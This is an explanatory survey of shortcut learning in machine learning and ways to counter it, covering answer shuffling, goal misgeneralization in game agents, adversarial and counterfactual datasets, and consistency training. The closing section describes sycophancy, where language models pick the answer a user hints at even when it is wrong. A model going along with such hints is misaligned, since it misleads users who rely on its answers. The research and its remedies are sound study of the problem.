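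The comparison is also uneven because both successful orders had six runs (one run of the sorted order stalled at 20–25%), while the fresh shuffles had only one. A network trained with fresh shuffles can also generalise long after it has memorised its examples, so the 0.30% result from 5,000 epochs might not be a permanent limit.

With more data, the difference nearly disappeared. In a smaller version of the task, modulo 97, the network saw 26.5% of all possible pairs. Over five runs at the usual setting of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, both fixed orders averaged 230 epochs to learn the task and fresh shuffles averaged 253. With a tenth of that penalty, all three still learned the task, but the fixed orders took 1,206 and 1,375 epochs and fresh shuffles took 1,776.

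## How does randomising training data make a shortcut useless?

If a developer wants a model to ignore the order of some items, they can randomise that order in the training data. The model then gains nothing by learning to use the order, provided that certain conditions hold, and these are easy to miss.

### Independence

Call the content of a question X, meaning its wording and its options in no particular order. Call the right option Y and the order of the options C. If someone sets C by chance, without regard to X or Y, then

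P(Y | X, C) = P(Y | X)

Anyone who knows the content learns nothing more about the right option from seeing a randomised order. The same is true of a model that understands only part of the content, because the order doesn't depend on that part either. So using the order can't raise a model's expected score, however little the model knows.

A quiz can contain a shortcut even if each letter is right equally often. Suppose a quiz has equal numbers of questions on four subjects, and the right answer is always A in history, B in geography, C in mathematics and D in biology. Always choosing A scores only 25%, but a model that recognises the subject can score 100% without knowing any of the answers. Counting the letters wouldn't reveal this shortcut. Shuffling the options removes it, along with any other unnoticed link between content and position.

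### The quiz, shuffled

In the 70% quiz, position carries about 0.64 of the 2 bits needed to record each right letter, or 640 bits over 1,000 items.

If the developer shuffles the options of all 1,000 items, the right answer will be at A about 250 times. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 14, so the count will usually fall between 222 and 278. The unevenness left by a typical shuffle carries only about 2 bits of information over the whole set, and the next shuffle will make different letters more common.

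Going by content alone, the model gave A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.5, but the skewed key made A the better answer. Shuffling gives every letter the same weight, 0.25, so B is again right half the time and A 30% of the time.

The adjustments to the weights change in the same way. In the logistic regression example, a shortcut of size 5 that agreed with the label 95% of the time had an average first pull of 2.25. If it agrees only half the time, the average pull is 0.5 × (0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5) = 0. The shortcut is still five times as large as the intended feature, but its size no longer affects the average pull.

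If the developer shuffles the answers only once, each question's right answer keeps the same letter for the rest of training, and a large network can memorise which letter goes with which question. Reshuffling in every epoch makes those memories useless. One shuffle is enough for a test. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, shuffled the answers once in SpuriVerse, a set of 1,200 questions about pictures in which more than 60% of the right answers had been at B.

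Including each item in all four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) balances the answer positions exactly, so the right answer appears at each letter 1,000 times in 4,000 examples. But this makes the training set four times as large, and most options keep the same neighbours, as in cyclic averaging. Using all 24 orders would vary the neighbours too, but it would make the training set 24 times its original size.

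### Why forced balance differs from chance

Anyone who has seen three of an item's four rotations can work out where the right answer is in the fourth. This does no harm if the network processes each copy separately, but it would if all four were in the same prompt. Exams have a similar problem because candidates see many questions at once.

Exam producers balance the key to offset the preference for middle positions that *Guess where* found in question writers. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, describe the rules that Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation used for its university entrance test. In a section of 25 four-option questions:

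- Each letter had to be right between four and nine times.
- No letter could be right more than three times in a row.
- No letter could be missing from about a dozen consecutive questions.

In a simulation of 100,000 random keys, only about 17% met these rules and a looser one requiring a few short runs.

The producer of the SAT, the American admissions test, did not publish its policy, so Bar-Hillel and Attali inferred it from ten published tests with 1,280 questions. Random answer keys of that length would contain about seven runs of four or more identical letters, but the real ones had none. Among five-option questions, the right letter was the same as in the previous question 16% of the time, instead of the expected 20%. All 30 of the short sections used every letter at least once, whereas a random key for ten five-option questions leaves out at least one letter about half the time.

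A candidate can exploit this with what Bar-Hillel and Attali call the Underdog strategy. The candidate answers every question they know, counts how often they have used each letter, and gives the least-used letter for all the rest. If the section is perfectly balanced and the candidate knows every answer but one, they can work out the last letter with certainty.

Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 candidates at each of nine levels of knowledge, all taking the ten real tests. A random guess is right about 20% of the time. The gains below are on the verbal part, compared with guessing at random:

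| Questions known | Underdog guesses that are right | Gain in SAT points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 13 |
| 70% | 30% | 16 |
| 50% | 27% | 14 |
| 10% | 22% | 10 |

The gain was 10 to 16 points across all nine levels. The paper puts this at about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching. The simulated candidates were never wrong about what they knew, so real candidates would probably gain somewhat less.

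None of this works against a random key, because a guess among k options is right with probability 1/k whatever letters came before. A random key will sometimes contain a long run or leave out a letter, but nobody can use that to predict the next answer. The Israeli institute switched to random keys in 1999 because of this work, and *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, 2004) also concludes that randomising is better than balancing.

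The same risk arises in training a language model if several questions share a prompt. Suppose each prompt has three worked examples and a test question, and the developer makes each of A, B, C and D the right answer exactly once. The test question's answer is then always the letter missing from the examples' answers. Nowak and colleagues found that models can pick up on a letter that repeats across five worked examples, so a model could plausibly learn to pick up on a missing one. Choosing the position of each right answer independently at random avoids this.

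### CoinRun: a few exceptions can be enough

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

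The agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

Even a program that ignores the coin can get it, because the coin is often in the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that blindly moved and jumped to the right.

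Langosco and colleagues then varied the percentage of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of levels did, the agent ran past the coin far less often, and higher percentages reduced this further.

Position was still a very good cue in that training set, because the coin was at the right-hand end in at least 98% of levels. But only going to the coin now earned the reward every time. If moving right finds a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time, an agent that ignores the coin fails in about 45% of those levels, or 0.9% of all levels. An agent that goes to the coin avoids this small loss without losing reward elsewhere.

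A student who doesn't know the answer to a quiz question has no such alternative. If a developer shuffles only some of the items in the 70% quiz, leaning towards A remains worthwhile:

| Items shuffled | Score for "always A" | Information in position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| 2% | 69.1% | 0.62 bits |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.17 bits |
| 90% | 29.5% | 0.01 bits |
| All | 25% | None |

Even with half the items shuffled, the model that preferred B by 0.5 to 0.3 on content still does better by answering A. A few exceptions to the shortcut are therefore enough only when the intended feature always gives the right answer and the model can learn to use it. For hard questions, the developer has to shuffle every item.

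Randomising 2% of the training data isn't always enough, even in games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, of training levels in which following the cue was not a good way to reach the goal. They used three maze games. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and most training levels had so few keys that collecting all of them was a good strategy. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on a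 fixed mixture of levels, learned to follow the cue instead of the goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game.

They also prove why rare exceptions to a cue can fail to stop an agent from learning to follow it. If the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the cue loses at most α on average, where α is the share of levels in which following it is a mistake. Training never finds exactly the best possible agent. If it accepts any agent whose average score is within ε of the best, it can accept one that follows the cue whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn. Their remedy is to seek out levels where the agent does badly, which is a form of selecting data against the model.

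### Shuffled premises

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, randomised the order of premises in logic problems that ask a model whether a conclusion follows. They took about 1,000 training problems from each of three datasets, FOLIO, RuleTaker and LogicNLI, and added one copy of each problem with the premises shuffled and the answer unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset separately, with and without the copies, and tested them on new problems with the premises in their original order and in a shuffled order.

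The table shows average accuracy over the three sets, in percent, with the original order first and the shuffled order second:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Original problems only | With shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 48.2 / 46.2 | 62.9 / 61.8 | 70.7 / 69.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40.3 / 38.3 | 54.9 / 52.9 | 63.1 / 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 / 45.6 | 44.2 / 44.5 | 58.7 / 58.4 |

Training on shuffled copies improved every model by a wide margin. Mistral's gain of about 14 points is a special case because fine-tuning on the original problems had made it slightly worse than no fine-tuning.

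But the results don't look like training removed a harmful cue. Before the extra training, shuffling the premises in the test problems lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy by only 1.1 points. The drop should have been much larger if the model had relied heavily on premise order. After training with shuffled copies, the drop was 1.7 points. The model's accuracy rose almost as much on shuffled tests as on the original order, so most of the gain must have come from something other than closing the gap between the two. LLaMA2-13B fits the expected pattern better, because its gap fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. These figures are averages, which can hide many changed answers.

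The shuffled copies double the amount of training data, so He and colleagues also compared models after the same number of training steps. The models trained with shuffled copies still did better, and their lead grew as training went on, so extra steps cannot be the explanation. However, in the same number of steps, a model without the copies is trained on each exact text more often and has more chance to memorise it. Shuffling may help mainly by making the wording of a problem harder to memorise as a whole, which would also explain why accuracy rose in both orders.

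Training on random orders generally worked better than training on one kind of reordering. On RuleTaker, the researchers grouped the shuffled orders by Kendall's tau, from a near-complete reversal to almost the original order, and trained models on one group at a time. Random shuffling gave the best result in five of six comparisons. The exception was LLaMA2-13B on problems in the original order, which scored 73.2% after training on nearly unchanged orders and 72.2% after random shuffling.

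In another experiment on RuleTaker, accuracy on problems in their original order rose from 77.3% with one shuffled copy of each training problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. That fall doesn't follow from the independence argument. He et al. attribute it to excessive augmentation.

### What shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling works only if the developer can change the cue without changing the right answer. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of a list, and "both A and B" becomes wrong when the options move. A study by He and colleagues faced a similar problem when shuffling the steps of written solutions, because some steps use the results of earlier ones. The researchers therefore allowed only orders that kept each step after the steps it depended on. When they ignored these dependencies, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on shuffled FOLIO problems fell from 76.9% to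 69.2%. The loss was smaller on the other two datasets, where the steps depended less on each other.

Some cues are impossible to shuffle. The hospital where a chest X-ray was taken is fixed, for example, so the developer has to balance the cases between hospitals instead, as Zech and colleagues did. Both methods require someone to suspect the cue first.

Shuffling may also leave a habit from earlier training. Fine-tuning on shuffled data removes the incentive to use position, but a model can start with a preference that it learned during pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text. The logistic regression example shows how such a preference could survive. Suppose the shortcut contributes 1 to the model's answer at the start, and now agrees with the label only half the time:

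- If the intended feature also contributes 1, the average pull on the shortcut's weight is −0.95, so the weight shrinks quickly.
- If the intended feature contributes 6, the pull is only about −0.014, because the model already gets almost everything right.

Training on shuffled data does little to correct a habit when the examples are easy for the model. The habit can then affect the model's answers to harder questions, where it is less confident.

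There is little direct evidence that models learn a preference for certain answer positions in pretraining. Jeong and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku still chose some positions more than others after they shuffled the options in a test, though their measure of unevenness, where 0 is perfectly even, fell from 0.0191 to 0.0033. They suggest that the remaining unevenness comes from pretraining or from the structure of the prompt, but they didn't retrain the model, so they couldn't separate the two. The fall also doesn't show that the preference weakened, because shuffling spreads the right answers more evenly across positions, which makes the choices of a model that is usually right more even too.

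Randomising one cue leaves the others in place. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line that they placed at random, so its location was useless as a cue. When they then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, and randomising the location did not separate them. In a quiz, the right option might also tend to be the longest. If a model has been relying on the option's letter, shuffling the options removes the signal that was keeping it from learning other features, but it could then learn to use length instead of learning the subject.

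### Building order invariance into the network

A developer can also remove the network's access to the order of the options. Attention combines information from different words in a weighted sum, which is the same whatever the order of its terms. Order affects a typical language model in two ways, through causal attention and through the position encoding, which marks each word's place in the text.

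*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces set-based prompting, which removes order cues from both the position numbers and the attention between options. Every option starts at the same position number, so if the question is ten words long, the first word of each option counts as word 11. The options can't attend to each other, but any text after them can attend to them all. The method needs no retraining, and the researchers prove that it makes the model's output the same for every order of the options.

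The guarantee can reduce accuracy. On MMLU, the researchers tested some of the models with ordinary prompts in all 24 orders of the options. For the Llama 2 models, set-based prompting scored within or above the middle half of the ordinary prompts' accuracies. For Llama 3, it scored as low as ordinary prompts did with the worst order. The researchers suggest that accuracy can fall because the format is unfamiliar to the models, because they do less computation, and because they lose information when they can't take one option into account while reading another.

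Set-based prompting also rules out labelling the options "A" to "D", because the letters would bring back the order that the method removed. The researchers separated the options with quotation marks instead. On part of MMLU, putting numbers back raised accuracy in every order but broke the guarantee that the order of the options doesn't affect the output.

In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions in set-based form to make the format familiar. The standard loss lowered accuracy, but a loss that rewards a clear gap between the right option and the best wrong one raised it, including on two sets of questions not used in training. Fine-tuning on set-based questions also beat fine-tuning on ordinary ones when the test used the set-based format. That comparison favours the model trained in the test format, so it doesn't show that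 set-based training beats ordinary training with ordinary prompts.

Other designs build in the same property. *Set-LLM* (2025) modifies a language model's architecture and reports no loss of accuracy or speed. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) proves the property for a model that chooses among listed options. The proof holds only up to rounding, since a computer can get slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

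Training on shuffled data doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer for every order, and it is unclear whether a standard language model could learn a method that does. One such method would be to put shuffled items back into a standard order before answering. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified, attention-only model with causal attention can't learn to do this. The proof doesn't rule out other methods.

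The architectural approach also needs someone to mark which items form an unordered set. The model then can't learn to favour a position among those items, even if the answer key is skewed across all its training questions, and it can still use order everywhere else.

In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) leave the language model's position bias in place and control the order in which it receives the options. They noticed that some orders improve a model's accuracy, so they trained a separate network to choose a good one. This network is designed to be permutation-equivariant, which means that rearranging its input rearranges its output in the same way. They aim to give the language model the options in the same order however they first appeared, much as Runoff does by ranking the candidates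 first.

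## What does adversarial training data add, and where does it fail?

Shuffling doesn't help when nobody has noticed a cue, or when changing the cue would also change the right answer. Natural language inference datasets contain many such cues.

### Labels without the premise

The best-known example is SNLI, a predecessor of MNLI with about 550,000 training pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It scored about 53% on MNLI.

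The clues came from the writers' habits. Words such as "nobody" and "no" pointed to a contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. General words like "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors.

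*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues when language models replaced the human writers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses from different models contain some of the same clues.

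A developer can't randomise "nobody" the way they can randomise an option's letter, because swapping it for "somebody" changes the meaning of the sentence. Even the most telling words are fairly rare, so a developer would have to find many of them. Adversarial training data doesn't require a list of cues, because a simple model, or a person trying to fool a model, looks for examples on which shortcuts fail.

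The word "adversarial" also describes tiny, deliberate alterations that make an image classifier change its answer. To train against those, a developer computes a small change that raises the model's error on a particular picture, then trains the model to keep its answer despite the change. The data discussed here instead consists of ordinary examples. Training a model to resist tiny alterations wouldn't stop it from learning that "nobody" suggests a contradiction.

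### Filtering out predictable examples

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes examples that a simple model can predict too easily. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. On SNLI it works like this:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and discard that tenth. Use the trained model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
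2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete a batch of the highest-scoring examples and return to step 2. Stop when too few examples score above a threshold, or when the data reaches a target size.

Retraining after every batch is important because removing one cue can create another. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a new cue.

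The 70% quiz has the same problem. If a developer deletes the 700 of its 1,000 items that "always A" gets right, A is never right in the remaining 300, and a model can learn to avoid A. A developer deleting those items in batches would ideally stop when each letter was right 100 times. That removes the cue but leaves only 400 items, whereas shuffling the options keeps all 1,000. So filtering is a poor substitute when the developer can shuffle.

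The filter reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full set, the filtered set and a random set of the same size as the filtered one. They then tested it on the HANS pairs where the three crude rules mislead, with these accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
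| Filtered | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |
| Random, same size | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |

The filtered set did best with a third of the data, though the constituent scores varied a lot between runs. It did about as well as the full set on two other collections of test pairs.

In image classification, the benefit of filtering didn't make up for the lost data. A classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of unusually hard pictures, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset.

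A stricter filter left 92,000 SNLI examples, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete examples that are easy for good reasons. For instance, a model needs to learn that "dog" implies "animal".

The filter is also limited by the model that supplies its numbers. When an older model supplied them instead of RoBERTa, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the remaining data, evidently because the filter had left in many regularities that RoBERTa could use.

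*A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) describes a similar failure in VCR, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The dataset's designers used an adversarial model to suggest wrong options, but in 67.8% of the questions, the right option still shared the most references with the question. A model could therefore often choose it without looking at the picture.

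### Writing examples that fool a model

ANLI, the harder dataset on which newer models depend more on word order, came from people trying to fool a model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected it in three rounds, each with the following steps:

1. A writer receives a short passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The current model labels the pair. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
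3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third breaks any tie.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and use it in the next round.

The test sets contain only confirmed failures, but the training data also includes attempts that the model got right. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples. BERT was the target in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two. Fooling the model became harder, and confirmed failures fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.6% in the third.

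RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on ANLI's three test sets, where chance is about 33%. Adding ANLI and a fact-checking dataset to the training data raised these scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, while the SNLI score stayed at 92.6%. Replacing some of the ordinary examples with an equal number from ANLI had a similar effect, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

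The results look less impressive when the model sees only the hypothesis. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test, in percent. The first two columns use all the training data, and the last uses only SNLI and MNLI:

| Round | Both sentences | Hypothesis only | Hypothesis only, SNLI and MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8 | 49.7 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 32.2 |

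The clues in SNLI and MNLI hypotheses were useless on ANLI. But ANLI had its own clues, which let a model do nearly as well without the premise as with it in the second and third rounds. Nie and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to the difficulty of the tests. They point out that a model trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MNLI, so the data must teach some real inference. That seems right, but the people who wrote ANLI's examples also appear to have replaced old habits with new ones that left clues to the answer.

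### A randomised comparison

Adversarial and ordinary datasets usually have different writers and source texts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of trying to fool a model. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by randomly assigning crowd workers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All three used the same Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

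The researchers then made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first held questions that had fooled BERT, the second a random selection from the people trying to fool it, and the third ordinary questions. They trained models on each set alone and in combination with 23,100 existing questions, and tested them on twelve outside datasets. Averaging the published results over the twelve gives these percentages of exactly correct answers:

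| New questions | BERT, alone | BERT, combined | RoBERTa, alone | RoBERTa, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 23.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Random, from the same writers | 30.2 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary | 33.2 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Training on ordinary questions gave higher scores in every column. But on adversarial tests from earlier work, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. Adversarial questions also helped RoBERTa on DROP, the only one of the twelve datasets that Kaushik and colleagues single out as adversarially made.

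The writers' choice of questions may explain this. In the held-out portions of the data, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers looking for a bonus had reason to avoid them. A different model trained on those questions would get less practice with dates, whether or not it was already good at them. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT widens this gap, which may be why training on them gave worse results than training on a random selection from the same writers.

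Defenders of adversarial data can reply that it is meant to supplement ordinary data, as it did in Nie and colleagues' main models. When each kind was added to existing questions, the random adversarial selection came within 0.7 points of ordinary questions for RoBERTa. However, RoBERTa averaged 46.6% with the existing questions alone, so neither kind added much. The comparison also covered only one round of writing, and part of the case for ANLI's method is that the model improves from round to round.

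### Editing examples until the answer changes

Counterfactually augmented data pairs each example with a slightly edited version that has a different right answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started with 2,500 film reviews and 2,500 SNLI pairs.

Workers rewrote each review to reverse its opinion, keeping it coherent and making only necessary changes. One worker changed a "worst ever" scene to a "wildest ever" scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. For the SNLI pairs, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and three more people checked the result. This produced 1,707 edited reviews and 6,664 edited sentence pairs for training, at a total cost of about $10,800.

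Small edits are useful because they leave the other words unchanged. In the original data, "horror" predicts a negative review. If an editor turns a negative review into a positive one without changing that word, it appears once with each label. The word doesn't predict the label across the two versions, so the average initial gradient on its weight is zero, as it is for the position of a shuffled option. The editors only had to know what makes a review positive, not that "horror" was a cue. However, any phrases they habitually add could become new cues.

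A linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 85.1% on other original reviews and 54.3% on edited ones. When half of its training reviews were replaced with edited versions, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by about the same amount on originals and rose from 86.1% to 95.1% on edited reviews. It also rose by about four or five points on unedited Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets.

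On SNLI, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0% after training on 500,000 original pairs and 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones. Part of this drop came from the smaller training set, since training on 8,300 original pairs gave 60.2%. The edits account for the remaining 16 points or so. They made the hypothesis a much weaker clue to the label because the same hypothesis now appeared with different premises and different labels.

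When BERT was given both sentences, replacing original training pairs with edited ones raised its accuracy on pairs with an edited premise from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. Some loss on ordinary pairs is expected, since the clues still work on them.

A model might also learn to recognise edited text and treat it as a separate task. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Small edits give a model little variety to learn from. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more loosely, and in some settings these rewrites worked better as training data than the hand-edited versions.

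### When one shortcut replaces another

A network that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another, such as an option's length instead of its letter. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by building datasets with two shortcuts and treating only one as known.

They trained BERT on six tasks and used several methods to counter the known shortcut. One method, reweighting, gives less weight to examples that the known shortcut already answers. It brought reliance on that shortcut down to about chance. The table shows how often BERT's predictions agreed with the hidden shortcut, where 50% means no influence, and its accuracy on questions with neither shortcut. Each cell gives the percentage before and after reweighting:

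| Task | Agreement with hidden shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 53 → 59 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Which of two sums is greater | 61 → 90 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Is either sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 69 → 99.5 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| What does a pronoun refer to | 73 → 100 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

On the two tasks BERT couldn't do, it switched almost completely to the hidden shortcut. A developer who tested only for the known shortcut would have thought the method had worked.

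Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut from the data and countered the known one, which was the only one left. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed near 50%. On the easiest task, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. So countering every shortcut helped only when BERT could learn the task. This failure reflects the limits of BERT as much as those of the method, and a current language model would answer the pronoun questions easily.

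Filtering did badly in these tests when most examples contained the known shortcut, because deleting those examples left too little to learn from. When some labels were wrong, filtering also led to more reliance on the hidden shortcut than any other method did.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing one shortcut could increase a model's reliance on another, which they called a "Whac-a-Mole" problem. One of their image sets had two misleading cues, the background and an object that tended to appear with each class.

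Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a model can appear to rely more on a shortcut even if it gives that shortcut the same weight as before. In Alavi's linear model, each feature adds its strength to the score if it agrees with the label and subtracts it if it disagrees. A positive total gives the right answer. Suppose the intended feature has strength 4, the background 5 and a watermark 3:

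| Test pictures | No shortcut removed | Watermark removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2 | −1 | 7 | 4 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Both mislead | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

With no shortcut removed, the model gets the first row right because the watermark helps outweigh the background. Removing the watermark makes the model get these pictures wrong, although the background's strength stays at 5. The lowest total still rises from −4 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse. Removing only the background is enough here for the model to get every picture right, because the intended feature outweighs the watermark.

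Networks trained on photographs of birds showed the same pattern. The birds appeared against land or water, some with a watermark, and both the background and the watermark usually matched the label in training. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark conflicted with the label, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

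In a test with eight shortcuts, Alavi removed four, and accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the remaining ones misled. This is evidence against the idea that a model trained to resist some cues will learn to resist cues in general. Shortcuts may also interact in more complicated ways in other settings. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one can reduce reliance on the strong one, but leaves open the question of how shortcuts interact.

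### Edits made by models

Image and language models can now propose and make the edits that once took crowd workers several minutes each. The edits must preserve the right answer, and another model often has to check that they do. In the bird photographs, Alavi randomised the backgrounds and then deliberately replaced the bird in 5% of the edited pictures while keeping the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. When Alavi also randomised the watermark, training tolerated more of these errors.

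Alavi also compared exact edits, made by programs using information about how the pictures had been put together, with edits from an image generator. On the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 66.5% with ordinary training, 78.9% with generated edits and 98.0% with exact ones. On the car pictures used by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, the figures were 20.0%, 72.0% and 94.1%. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but only 14–43% of the accepted ones changed the background from one type to the other, so the shortcut survived in most of the edited data.

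Recent gains on language tasks are smaller. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that discounts whatever a hypothesis-only model can predict, much as Ko and colleagues discounted the first sentence. Leaving this step out lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. This is weak evidence about the method's value elsewhere, since the clues it discounts still help on SNLI's test.

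A test on HANS is more informative because familiar shortcuts often lead to wrong answers on it. Alavi trained a model on MNLI with twelve kinds of automatic rewriting, and its HANS score rose from 59.0% to 64.7%. Choosing rewrites based on the model's mistakes gave 62.8%, which was no better than using every kind.

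## Does training a model to ignore a cue teach it when the cue is right?

In consistency training, a developer adds a cue such as "I believe the answer is B" to a question and trains the model to respond as it would have without the cue. Unlike automatic rewriting, this doesn't require anyone to check that the edit left the right answer unchanged. Researchers have used it mainly to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

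Users' hints are sometimes right. A model that resists wrong hints may just be giving every hint less weight. Learning to resist only the wrong ones is harder, because the model must still use the hints that are right.

### Four versions of the method

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use one formula for the whole family. When each prompt has one version with the cue and one without, it becomes

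L = E[ d( f(prompt with cue), f(prompt without cue) ) ]

Here f is something the developer measures in the model, d is how far two measurements differ, and E is the average over the training prompts. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller. The four versions differ mainly in the choice of f.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to produce the same output text with or without a cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer questions without a hint, then fine-tuned it to give the same reasoning and answer when the prompt contained one. On tasks that weren't in the training data, a hint made the model choose the suggested wrong option 23 percentage points more often before training and 3 points more often afterward.

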